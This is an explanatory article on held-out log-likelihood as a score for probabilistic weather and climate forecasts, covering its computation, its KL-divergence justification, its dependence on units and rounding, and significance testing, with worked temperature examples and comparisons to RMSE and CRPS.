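# Held-out log-likelihood and the usefulness of weather and climate forecasts

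## What held-out log-likelihood is and how it is computed

A probabilistic weather forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of temperature, wind or rainfall, while an ordinary forecast gives a single value. Held-out log-likelihood is one way to grade probabilistic forecasts. It is the average natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a fitted model gives to data not used in the fitting, and higher is better. Machine-learning researchers routinely use it to test whether a model generalises. Weather and climate researchers more often report other scores, but *Using Probabilistic Machine Learning to Better Model Temporal Patterns in Parameterizations* (Parthipan, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they also report held-out likelihood for every probabilistic model that allows it. The paper is about parameterization, the part of a weather or climate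 model that approximates processes too small for its grid. For example, a grid cell a hundred kilometres wide is too coarse to represent individual clouds, so a formula or a neural network estimates their combined effect from the cell's average temperature and humidity.

### One forecast and one observation

Take a forecast of tomorrow's midday temperature at an airport, in the form of a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 18$ °C and standard deviation $\sigma = 2$ °C. Its density at a temperature $x$ is

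$$p(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The temperature at midday turns out to be 21 °C. The fraction equals 0.199 and the exponential equals 0.325, so their product, the density, is 0.065 per degree. The natural logarithm of this density, −2.74, is the log-likelihood of the forecast in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Meteorologists usually reverse the sign, so that lower is better, and call the result the log score or ignorance. Here it is 2.74 nats, or 3.95 bits.

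The logarithm of the whole formula is easier to reason with:

$$\ln p(x) = -\ln\sigma-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The term $-\ln\sigma$ lowers the log-likelihood of a wide forecast regardless of the observed temperature. The squared term lowers the log-likelihood of any forecast that misses, and a three-degree miss lowers it far more if the forecast was narrow. The table compares three forecasts with the same mean of 18 °C but different spreads, on the 21 °C day and on a day when the temperature was 18.5 °C.

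| Forecast spread | Observed 21 °C | Observed 18.5 °C | Average of the two days | Long-run average if the true spread is 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | −5.42 | −1.04 | −3.23 | −2.92 |
| 2 °C | −2.74 | −1.64 | −2.19 | −2.11 |
| 3 °C | −2.52 | −2.03 | −2.27 | −2.24 |

The narrowest forecast scores best on the 18.5 °C day but very badly on the 21 °C day, when the widest forecast scores slightly better than the rest. The forecast with a spread of 2 °C has the best score over the two days combined, although it is not the best on either day alone.

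### Averaging over data kept out of training

In practice nobody picks $\sigma$ by hand. A model has adjustable parameters, and training sets them from past data, very often by making the log-likelihood of those data as high as possible. The log-likelihood of the training data is therefore a flattering number: a flexible enough model can fit the accidents of its sample as closely as the regularities. So researchers set part of the record aside, fit the model without it, and then compute

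$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p(y_n\mid \mathcal D),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the training data and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the held-out observations. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, define the measure this way under the name test log-likelihood. Many projects also keep a third portion, the validation set, for choosing between settings or deciding when to stop training. The held-out set proper then stays untouched until the end.

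The justification for the average runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $p$ for the true distribution of the weather and $q$ for the model's. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_p[\ln p(x)]-\mathbb E_p[\ln q(x)],$$

with both averages taken over weather that really follows $p$. This is the log-likelihood lost, on average, by forecasting with $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The term $\mathbb E_p[\ln p(x)]$ is the same for every model, since it depends on the weather alone. (With its sign reversed it is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the weather is.) A model with a higher $\mathbb E_p[\ln q(x)]$ therefore has a smaller KL divergence from the truth. Nobody knows $p$, but the held-out average is an estimate of $\mathbb E_p[\ln q(x)]$, and as Deshpande and colleagues point out, the law of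 large numbers makes it converge on that quantity as independent test data accumulate, even if the model's family of distributions does not contain the true one. With enough independent test data, then, the model with the higher average is the one closer to the truth in the KL sense. With too little, sampling error can put the wrong one on top.

The last column of the table applies this to the airport. If the temperature really has a spread of 2 °C, even a perfect forecaster averages only −2.11 nats, because the weather itself is unpredictable. The forecast with a spread of 1 °C averages 0.81 nats less, which is its KL divergence, and a forecast with a spread of 4 °C would average 0.32 nats less. Overconfidence lowers the score more than underconfidence by the same factor. In the limiting case, a model that gives zero density to something that then happens has a log-likelihood of minus infinity.

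*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) shows the gap between performance on training data and on held-out data for real weather. It tests linear inverse models, which forecast by applying a fixed matrix to the present weather patterns, on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. Each model forecasts a normal distribution over 500 patterns, with a covariance matrix estimated from the model's errors on the training data. For these forecasts, the negative log-likelihood splits exactly into a term for the size of the held-out errors and a KL divergence between the actual covariance of those errors and the forecast covariance. Models that kept many patterns and trained on ERA5 alone had small training errors, so their forecasts had correspondingly small uncertainty. They scored poorly on held-out data because the KL term grew sharply, which a score on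 the training data would not have shown.

### Blocks of time instead of random days

It is hard to keep test data independent of training data in weather forecasting, because one day's pressure map looks much like the next day's. If a researcher randomly splits days into training and test sets, nearly every test day will be next to a training day, and a model that has only memorised the training days will score well on the test days.

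The remedy is to hold out a continuous stretch of time, preferably with a gap before it. Parthipan and Wischik (2022), in *Don't Waste Data*, trained models on three simulated chaotic systems and kept a buffer between the training, validation and held-out sequences, with 30,000 steps in the held-out sequence. *Can Deep Generative Models Reproduce Non-Stationary Gaussian Random Fields?* (2026) splits ERA5 by calendar year, training models on 1959–2009 (about 18,600 daily temperature fields) and testing them on 2015–2022 (about 2,900 fields). None of the AI weather models compared in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) had training data from after 2020, so all six test events were out of sample.

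A gap separates the test period from the training period, but neighbouring days within the test period are still similar, so a week-long heatwave provides much less information than seven independent observations.

### Scoring a sequence

A weather record is a sequence, and a model's probability for a whole sequence factors by the chain rule:

$$\ln p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid x_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},\dots,x_0).$$

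Each term scores the forecast for one step, given everything observed before it. Suppose a crude model forecasts each day's temperature with a normal distribution centred on the previous day's temperature, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and three successive days bring 18, 21 and 20 °C. The forecast for the second day is centred at 18 and scores −2.74. The forecast for the third day is centred at 21, the observed temperature, and scores −1.74. The total score is −4.47. The three-degree error on the second day doesn't carry over into the third day's forecast, because each forecast starts from the observed temperature. Training by the same procedure is called teacher forcing.

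The rule works for blocks as well as for single steps. *Gaussian Process Modeling of Time Series* (2026) treats a whole evaluation period as one draw from a joint normal distribution, conditional on the training period. With $m$ evaluation points, mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the held-out log-likelihood is

$$-\tfrac12\left[(y-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)+\ln|\Sigma|+m\ln(2\pi)\right],$$

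the many-variable version of the airport formula. The log-likelihood of the complete record, at the parameters fitted to the training part, is then the training log-likelihood plus this number.

Adding up the log-likelihoods of separately issued forecasts as though their errors were independent is a different calculation and a common shortcut. Jewson (2018; first version 2003) noted in *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts* that this may overrate forecasts with autocorrelated errors, but that the ranking of forecasts might often stay the same.

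### What each kind of model allows

Whether these sums can be computed depends on the model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts generative models, which are neural networks that learn a distribution and draw new samples from it, largely by whether they allow this.

Some give an exact value. A model that outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution is the simplest case. Autoregressive models, which produce a sequence one element at a time, have the chain rule built in. The neural network of Parthipan and colleagues belongs here: it computes the next state from known physics plus a learnt correction plus normally distributed noise, so the likelihood of each step is the normal density of whatever the physics and the correction leave unexplained. Normalising flows are exact too. They turn simple noise $z$ into data $x$ through an invertible function $f$, and

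$$\ln p(x)=\ln p(z)+\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the determinant corrects for stretching. If $f$ doubles every distance along a line, it halves the density there. The price is that the network must stay invertible, which restricts its design.

Latent-variable models assume that each observation $x$ depends on hidden variables $z$, so that $p(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$. When the model uses a neural network, researchers can't compute this integral exactly and must use a bound or an estimate. A variational autoencoder adds a second network, the encoder, which gives a distribution over values of $z$ likely to have produced a given $x$. Researchers can use it to compute a lower bound on $\ln p(x)$. The gap between the bound and $\ln p(x)$ equals the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the correct distribution of $z$ given $x$, and is generally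 unknown. Comparing one model's bound with another's exact value can therefore make the first model look worse than it is. Researchers can instead estimate $p(x)$ by importance sampling, which means drawing many values of $z$ from the encoder and averaging $p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$ divided by the encoder's density.

For diffusion models the value comes out of a numerical integration. Such a model learns to remove noise from data, and a differential equation built from the trained network links every weather map to a pattern of pure noise. To score a real map, one starts from the map, follows the equation towards the noise in small steps, and adds up how much the flow expands or contracts on the way:

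$$\ln p(x_0)=\ln p(x_T)+\int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt.$$

Here $x_0$ is the map, $x_T$ the noise it becomes, and $v$ the velocity of the flow. The density of $x_T$ comes from a plain normal distribution. The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v$ is a sum with one term for every value on the map, which takes too much computation to evaluate directly, so *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) estimates it with random vectors. That estimate is unbiased, and averaging over more runs makes its error as small as one likes. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes the likelihood of diffusion models as typically only approximate. This is consistent with an unbiased estimate of the divergence, because averaging removes the estimate's randomness but not the errors of the solver and the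 trained network.

Computing the likelihood takes considerable computer time. In *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) computed likelihoods for a model that generates global atmospheric states, using 56 integration steps and three random vectors at each step. They needed two integrations per state, one with and one without an extra term that steers the model towards tropical cyclones, and together these slowed the work elevenfold.

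Generative adversarial networks do not provide a likelihood. The generator learns to make samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real data, but it does not give a density for them. Parthipan and colleagues estimated a likelihood for one of these networks by adding normal noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, to the generator's correction term and then using importance sampling. The result belongs to the altered model and depends on the noise chosen, because with so small a spread any appreciable miss lowers the likelihood enormously. Similarly, someone has to fit a density to an ensemble from a conventional weather model before likelihood can be used to score its forecasts.

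### The other measures of a forecast

An ensemble is a set of forecasts from one system, which forecasters treat as samples from its forecast distribution. For example, Parthipan and Wischik ran 40 forecasts from each of 500 starting states. The most familiar score, root mean square error (RMSE), uses only the ensemble's mean. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between a single-valued forecast and the outcome. All three forecasts in the table have the same mean, with errors of 3 and 0.5 °C on the two days, so they all have an RMSE of 2.15 °C. Jewson showed that RMSE and likelihood rank two normal forecasts in the same order if both have the same constant spread. If the spreads differ, the two rankings may differ too.

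The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes in the whole distribution and keeps the units of the variable. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\right]^2dz,$$

where the bracketed indicator is 0 below the outcome and 1 from there upwards. Lower is better. The airport forecast with a spread of 2 °C scores 1.99 °C on the 21 °C day. A forecast that put all its probability on exactly 18 °C would score 3 °C, the plain absolute error.

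Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. It should rain on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent chance of rain. For a continuous variable such as temperature, calibration is checked by finding the percentile of each outcome within its own forecast distribution. The 21 °C reading, for example, lies at the 93rd percentile of the airport forecast. Over many days the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a pile-up at both ends means that the forecasts are too narrow. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is, regardless of the outcome, so a forecast with a spread of 1 °C is sharper than one with a spread of 3 °C even on a day when it fails. Climatology, the long-run distribution for the place and season, can be well calibrated but too broad to help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in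 *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, cite the usual goal of making forecasts as informative as possible, subject to being calibrated.

Tests of a model can be offline or online. In an offline test, the model receives recorded true states as input, and its predictions are not fed back into it. For example, a cloud parameterization might receive the recorded temperature and humidity of a grid cell and predict the heating there. In an online test, the model runs forward on its own output. The predicted heating changes the cell's temperature, which becomes the input for the next step, and small errors can compound over years of simulated time. Held-out log-likelihood is an offline measure because it is computed step by step along the true record.

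### The case for the measure

Much of the log score's theoretical appeal is that it is strictly proper. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) shows how a score that isn't proper can reward the wrong forecast. One such score is the density the forecast gave to the outcome, without a logarithm. If the airport temperature truly has a mean of 18 °C and a spread of 2 °C, a forecast of that distribution gets an average density of 0.141 per degree, while a forecast with the same mean and a spread of only 0.1 °C gets 0.199. Taking the logarithm fixes this because, by the KL inequality, any forecast that differs from the true distribution has a lower expected log score. The squared error of the forecast mean is proper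 but not strictly so, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same score, however wrong it is otherwise. CRPS is strictly proper under mild conditions, so propriety alone does not single out the log score. The log score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the value that occurred, and statisticians disagree over whether that is a merit.

A stronger practical argument for likelihood is that it covers the joint distribution, including how variables move together. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, measured how much this can matter. Their model forecasts five variables at 96 South Korean weather stations (temperature, humidity, wind speed and two measures of pressure) as one joint normal distribution, from 1 to 48 hours ahead. They then removed the correlations and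 left the forecast for each single variable unchanged. This cannot affect any variable's RMSE, CRPS or calibration, but the joint log-likelihood fell by 2.3 to 4.6 nats per station, which means the probability density fell by a factor of ten to a hundred. Replacing the forecast-specific correlation matrices with one fixed matrix lowered it by 0.38 to 1.46 nats.

The two pressures probably account for much of the larger loss, because they are almost identical at any one station. Without the correlations, the forecast spread of the difference between them widened ninefold at 1 hour and 32-fold at 48 hours. For another combination, rare hot and dry conditions, replacing the learnt correlations improved the Brier score, the squared error of the event's forecast probability, by 1.4 to 4.2 per cent at leads of 6 hours or more. A gain in joint likelihood shows that some dependence is better modelled,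 but it may not be the one a particular user needs.

Parthipan and colleagues also argue that it is wasteful to leave likelihood unused. A researcher can invent a separate statistic to check each of a model's correlations in time or between places, but the likelihood of the full sequence already accounts for them all, without anyone having to decide in advance which features matter. Likelihood can also reveal faults that the customary statistics miss, since a model that does well on those statistics but badly on likelihood must have one. Jewson similarly argued to meteorologists that one measure could be used for temperature and rainfall, for several places and lead times at once, and for fitting a forecast as well as judging it. Parthipan and Wischik used held-out likelihood to compare their models but also reported the error and spread of ensemble forecasts, because they considered likelihood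 hard to interpret and nobody runs a climate model to obtain it.

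## Why the size of a log-likelihood is hard to read

Suppose a forecasting centre issues next-day temperature forecasts for two weather stations, one on the coast and one far inland. Given what the centre knows today, tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a spread of 1 °C at the coast and 3 °C inland. The centre forecasts exactly these distributions, so nobody with the same information could do better at either station. The squared error then averages $\sigma^2$, the last term of the normal log-likelihood averages one half, and the long-run average is

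$$\mathbb E[\ln p(x)]=-\ln\sigma-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\tfrac12\approx-\ln\sigma-1.42.$$

A perfect forecast averages −1.42 nats at the coast and −2.52 inland. The two forecasts are equally good, and the whole difference, $\ln 3=1.10$, arises because the spread of temperatures is three times as large inland. Even a bad coastal forecast, with its spread doubled to 2 °C, scores higher than the perfect inland one, averaging −1.74.

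The meaning of a zero log-likelihood also depends on whether the forecast gives a probability or a density. A forecast of rain or no rain gives a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0. A temperature forecast gives a density, which can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive. If a temperature were predictable to within a spread of 0.2 °C, a perfect forecast of it would average +0.19 nats.

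### Units

A density is probability per unit, so it depends on the unit. Let $y=g(x)$ be a smooth one-to-one conversion of the variable $x$. A small interval around $x$ holds the same probability after the conversion as before, but its width has changed by the factor $|dy/dx|$. The density must change by the inverse factor, and so

$$\ln p_Y(y)=\ln p_X(x)-\ln\left|\frac{dy}{dx}\right|.$$

A temperature difference of 1 °C is a difference of 1.8 °F, so converting from °C to °F subtracts $\ln 1.8=0.59$ nats from every log-likelihood. The perfect coastal forecast drops from −1.42 to −2.01. Converting air pressure from hectopascals to pascals subtracts $\ln 100=4.61$ nats. Machine-learning researchers often divide each variable by its standard deviation before training, which also changes the unit. If the standard deviation is 8 °C, this adds $\ln 8=2.08$ nats to every log-likelihood.

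Differences between models survive all this. The conversion term depends on the observation but not on the model, so it cancels when one log-likelihood is subtracted from another:

$$\ln p_Y^{A}(y)-\ln p_Y^{B}(y)=\ln p_X^{A}(x)-\ln p_X^{B}(x).$$

The coastal forecast with the doubled spread is 0.32 nats worse than the perfect one on either temperature scale. If the conversion is nonlinear, as when a modeller takes the logarithm of rainfall, the term it adds to the log-likelihood varies from day to day but is the same for both models on any one day.

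Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every CRPS by 1.8, so the ranking of forecasts stays the same. A nonlinear conversion can change the ranking. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that differences in log score stay the same under any smooth one-to-one conversion and gave an example in which the CRPS ranking changes. The example scores two forecasts of wind speed, first on speed and then on speed cubed, which is proportional to the power in the wind. Each forecast has two peaks, and both have the same shape but different centres. For observed speeds between 11.5 and about 11.9, one forecast has the better CRPS on speed and the other has the better CRPS on speed cubed, although each forecast contains the same information in either form.

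### The best attainable value

Even with fixed units, a reader cannot tell from a log-likelihood how much a model could still improve. The possible improvement is the model's KL divergence from the true distribution, and computing it requires the true distribution's average log-likelihood, which nobody knows.

Suppose a model averages −1.90 nats at some station. If the temperature there is unpredictable to within a spread of 1.6 °C, the best possible average is −1.89 and the model is nearly perfect. If a better model could use the same information to reduce the spread to 1 °C, the average could still improve by 0.48 nats. We can't tell which case applies from the −1.90 alone. The best possible average also falls as lead time grows, so a drop in likelihood from day 1 to day 10 may be due entirely to the atmosphere becoming less predictable.

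### Many variables and many steps

A record's total log-likelihood grows in size with its length. Perfect coastal forecasts total −42.6 nats over 30 days and −518 over a year. Gaps between models grow in the same way. A global grid with one-degree spacing has 64,800 points. If a normal forecast for the whole grid has exactly the right means and correlations but a spread that is 1 per cent too wide everywhere, it loses 0.0001 nats per point, which no user would notice. Over all 64,800 points the loss adds up to 6.4 nats, a factor of nearly 600 in density.

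Dividing by the number of values helps only partly. On a finer grid each point is easier to guess from its neighbours, so the average per value rises although the forecasts of the weather are no better. Shorter time steps have a similar effect, because each one-step forecast has less time to go wrong. If the spread grows with the square root of the step, halving the step adds 0.35 nats to every term. (A constant that depends on the time step also enters the results for the Lorenz 96 model, a simplified atmosphere that a later section takes up.)

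Two log-likelihoods can also differ because they are computed from different data. In *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?*, Cheng and Toda (2026) fitted one version of their model of American men's earnings to the changes in each man's earnings and the other versions to the levels, so they left the first version's log-likelihood out of the comparison. A history of ten earnings figures contains only nine changes, and those changes carry no information about whether the man started out rich or poor. A climate researcher would face the same problem when comparing the log-likelihood of a model of year-to-year temperature changes at a station with that of a model of the temperatures themselves.

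### Rounded data

Weather stations commonly record temperature to a tenth of a degree, but a continuous forecast also gives probability to the values in between, which never appear in the record. A forecaster can therefore exploit the rounding to raise the log-likelihood without predicting the weather any better. If the probability in each tenth-of-a-degree interval is concentrated in a spike 0.001 °C wide, centred on the value the station would record, the density at every recorded value rises a hundredfold and the log-likelihood rises by 4.61 nats per observation. Making the spikes ten times narrower adds another 2.30 nats, and the gain has no upper limit.

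*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* describes a machine-learning competition, organised by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, that asked entrants for probabilistic predictions instead of the usual single values. As Deshpande and colleagues recount, the organisers showed in 2005 that a continuous distribution can reach any log-likelihood on discrete data, such as rounded measurements, by concentrating its probability in ever smaller intervals. A flexible network trained to maximise likelihood may learn to do this without anyone intending it, and held-out data do not guard against it, because they are rounded in the same way.

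One remedy is to score the probability of the rounding interval instead of the density. The airport forecast of the previous section, with mean 18 °C and spread 2 °C, gives a probability of 0.0065 to temperatures between 20.95 and 21.05 °C, so a reading of 21.0 °C scores −5.04. The score has no unit and cannot exceed zero, and spikes inside the interval don't change it. Du mentions another remedy, combining the forecast with the distribution of the measurement error. If the thermometer has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the combined density can never exceed 4 per degree, however narrow the forecast is.

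Rainfall is an awkward case because many days record exactly zero. Modellers usually give dry days a separate probability and spread the rest over positive amounts as a density. Changing from millimetres to inches then adds 3.23 nats on wet days and nothing on dry ones, so the shift in the average depends on how often it rains at that location. Two models built this way are still comparable with each other, but not with a model that treats dry days as part of a density over amounts near zero, because on dry days only that model's log-likelihood depends on the unit of measurement.

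### Reading a difference

All of these obstacles are reasons to look at differences between models on the same data. A single score without a reference, as Du puts it, hardly provides any information. A difference does have a plain meaning. If model A averages 0.1 nats more than model B, then

$$\exp\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\ln\frac{p_A(y_n)}{p_B(y_n)}\right)=e^{0.1}=1.105,$$

so A gave the observations 10.5 per cent more density than B. The left-hand side is a geometric mean: if A gives twice B's density on one day and half of it on the next, the two days cancel. For a small enough interval around the outcome the same ratio holds for probabilities, and a lead of one bit, or 0.69 nats, means twice the probability. It also has a reading as a rate of return on bets, which belongs to the later section on what forecasts are worth to their users.

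Over 1,000 observations, an average lead of 0.1 nats per observation adds up to 100 nats, a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. A long record turns even a modest average lead into a factor that looks like overwhelming evidence, so the lead per observation, 10.5 per cent, is the more useful number to report.

The natural reference for a weather forecast is climatology. If the long-run temperature spread for the season is 2 °C at the coast and 6 °C inland, climatology averages −2.11 nats at the coast and −3.21 inland. The perfect forecasts gain 0.69 nats over climatology at both stations, which correctly shows that they are equally good. The gains match because the weather is equally predictable at both stations, with each perfect forecast having half the long-run spread. If the inland climatology had a spread of 4 °C, a perfect forecast there would gain only 0.29 nats. The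 gain measures how much the forecast improves on knowing the season, which depends on the place as well as the forecaster.

The baseline must come from the training years and be scored on the same days as the model. A poorly chosen baseline can make the model look better than it is. If the coastal climatology lumps all seasons together and has a spread of 5 °C, the gain rises from 0.69 to 1.61 nats, but more than half of the 1.61 nats comes from accounting for the time of year.

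Meteorologists often divide such a gain by the reference's score to get a percentage, called a skill score. With log-likelihoods, this percentage depends on the temperature unit. The coastal gain is 0.69 nats in either unit, but it is 33 per cent of climatology's 2.11 in Celsius and 26 per cent of its 2.70 in Fahrenheit. Skill scores are also improper in general, even when the underlying score is proper, as Bolin and Wallin (2019) note in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*. A forecaster may therefore get a better skill score by reporting something other than their belief, a problem that the plain difference in log-likelihood does not have.

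### Sampling error

One model may score a higher held-out log-likelihood than another by chance. Deshpande and colleagues give the standard way to calculate this uncertainty for independent test data. The standard error is the standard deviation of the individual observations' log-likelihoods divided by the square root of the number of observations, and the average log-likelihood plus or minus two standard errors is roughly a 95 per cent confidence interval. They call one model better only if its interval lies wholly above the other's. This rule is strict, but it was workable for them because they simulated test sets of 10,000 points or more.

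Weather records are shorter, and for them the rule wastes information. Suppose we compare the perfect coastal forecast with one whose spread is 1.25 °C instead of 1 °C, over 1,000 independent days. The expected average log-likelihoods are −1.419 and −1.462, with intervals of two standard errors, ±0.045 and ±0.029. These intervals overlap, so the rule doesn't show which forecast is better. But both forecasts score badly on the same surprising days, so they share most of their day-to-day variation. If we subtract one log-likelihood from the other on each day and compute the standard error of the differences, the perfect forecast leads by 0.043 ± 0.016, which is more than five standard errors from zero. This paired comparison needs no extra data.

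It still assumes that the days are independent. If the differences are correlated in time, with correlation $\rho_k$ between days $k$ apart, and $s$ is their standard deviation, the variance of their average over a long record is approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{N}\left(1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k\right).$$

If the correlation decays geometrically from a value of $\rho$ between neighbouring days, the bracket equals $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.6$ the bracket is 4, so the 1,000 days carry as much information as 250 independent ones, the standard error doubles, and the lead in the coastal example shrinks from 5.4 standard errors to 2.7. With $\rho=0.8$ the bracket is 9 and the lead falls to 1.8 standard errors, which is too small to be conclusive. The relevant correlation is that of the differences in score, which may be weaker or stronger than that of the temperature.

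Instead of estimating the correlations, one can cut the record into blocks long enough to be nearly independent, average the differences within each block, and compute the standard error from the block averages. One storm can upset the forecasts at all the stations in an area, so it is usually safest to keep all stations for a given period in one block. Cheng and Toda apply the same principle to 28,422 earnings figures from 4,683 men, treating each man's complete history as a single observation.

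They apply the econometrician Quang Vuong's test to those histories. It is a paired comparison of the kind just described. The average difference in log-likelihood, divided by its standard error, gives a number $z$ that follows a standard normal distribution in large samples if neither model is better. Vuong showed that "better" can mean closer to the truth in KL divergence, which allows a comparison even when both models are wrong, as weather models always are. The null hypothesis is that the two models are equally far from the truth. The models must not be nested, because the normal distribution does not apply when one is a special case of the other.

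Cheng and Toda's results show that the total lead means little without its standard error. Their best model, in which the size of earnings shocks depends on the man's current position, beat the runner-up by 85.4 nats, a factor of more than $10^{37}$ in density. But the lead was only 0.018 nats per man, and the differences between individual men were far larger, so $z$ was only 1.56, with a one-sided probability of 6 per cent. With normally distributed short-lived shocks, a model of job losses with lasting effects led the same runner-up by 198 nats, and $z$ was 1.48. When Cheng and Toda allowed both models heavier-tailed short-lived shocks, the runner-up led instead. Its lead was slightly smaller, at 188 nats, but $z$ was 4.28.

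These likelihoods were calculated on the data used to fit the models, which gives models with more parameters an advantage. Correcting for this changed each $z$ by at most 0.1. With held-out data, the correction is unnecessary and the rest of the arithmetic is the same.

### Calm and variable sites

The choice of score also affects how much each station counts in an average over many stations. Suppose the forecasts are off-centre by 0.5 °C at a coastal station and 1.5 °C at an inland one, which is half of the true spread in each case. For a normal forecast with the right spread, the expected loss in log-likelihood is half the square of the error measured in spreads, so it is $\tfrac12(0.5)^2=0.125$ nats at both stations. The expected loss in CRPS is three times as large inland, at 0.21 °C compared with 0.07 °C at the coast.

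Bolin and Wallin generalized this. They consider a forecast whose centre and spread differ from the true centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ by small amounts proportional to $\sigma$. They call a score locally scale invariant if the resulting expected loss does not depend on $\sigma$, to leading order. They proved that the log score has this property, under mild conditions on the shape of the distribution. For CRPS the loss is proportional to $\sigma$, and for squared error to $\sigma^2$. An average CRPS over a calm site and a variable site therefore mostly reflects the forecast at the variable one. In their example the two spreads are 0.1 and 1, so the same proportional error counts ten times as much at the variable site.

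This can determine which of two forecasters scores better. Suppose the first is off by half a spread at the coast and perfect inland, while the second is perfect at the coast and off by 0.4 of a spread inland. Summed over the two stations, the second loses less log-likelihood (0.08 nats against 0.125), but the first loses less in CRPS (0.07 °C against 0.13 °C).

For users who want equal weights but have only an ensemble, with no density to evaluate, Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS. With the sign arranged so that lower is better, it is

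$$\mathrm{SCRPS}=\frac{\mathbb E|X-y|}{\mathbb E|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\ln\mathbb E|X-X'|,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term divides the typical miss by the typical distance between two ensemble members, so that a given miss costs less if the forecast was uncertain. Taken alone, it would reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, and the logarithm is there to charge them for it. The score is strictly proper. The table gives the expected losses for two kinds of error.

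| Error in the forecast | Station | Log score (nats) | CRPS (°C) | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre off by half the true spread | Coast | 0.125 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Centre off by half the true spread | Inland | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.062 |
| Spread twice the true spread | Coast | 0.318 | 0.092 | 0.137 |
| Spread twice the true spread | Inland | 0.318 | 0.275 | 0.137 |

The weighting also affects how much data is needed to identify the right model. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 values whose volatility rose and fell over time, and counted how often each score ranked the true model above versions with the wrong spread. The log score and the scaled CRPS did almost equally well, and CRPS did considerably worse because a few volatile stretches dominated its average. All three would rank the true model first given a long enough series. Bolin and Wallin also considered a model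 of pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, where leaving out the 20 or so busiest segments halved the average CRPS.

The scaled CRPS is undefined for a single-valued forecast and for an ensemble whose members all agree, as they may when they all predict a dry day. Equal weighting also doesn't protect against bad data. For a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the error, while both versions of CRPS grow only in proportion to it, so a faulty thermometer reading distorts the log score most.

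Users do not always want equal weights. Bolin and Wallin give the example of a model of the number of cases of a disease in each county, where the expected number is proportional to the county's population. Populous counties have larger counts and larger spreads. Under a locally scale-invariant score, a miss of one standard deviation counts as much in a county of ten thousand people as in a county of a million, so each resident of the small county counts for more. A health service that wants every patient to count the same has reason to prefer a score like CRPS, which gives more weight to the larger counties.

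## Simple forecasts that likelihood and other scores rank in opposite orders

Two sound scores can rank the same pair of forecasts in opposite orders, even with unlimited test data. This is easiest to see in simulations, because the researcher chooses the true distribution and can calculate how far each forecast is from it.

### The right line with the wrong noise

Deshpande and colleagues built such a case with two straight-line models. They drew an input $x$ uniformly between 0 and 25 and set the outcome $y$ equal to $x$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. They then fitted both models to 100,000 of these pairs by maximum likelihood, after building one fault into each. The normal model correctly uses a line through the origin but assumes that the noise is normal.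 The Laplace model assumes the right kind of noise, but its line has to equal 0.45 at $x=0$.

| Model | Line | Noise | Held-out log-likelihood | RMSE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Right | Wrong | −1.420 | 1.000 (0.997 to 1.005) |
| Laplace | Wrong | Right | −1.389 | 1.025 (1.022 to 1.029) |

The Laplace model has a better likelihood than the normal model but a worse RMSE. Chance can't explain this, because the test set had 395,000 points. The log-likelihoods differ by 0.031, each with a standard error of 0.002, and the two RMSE intervals do not overlap.

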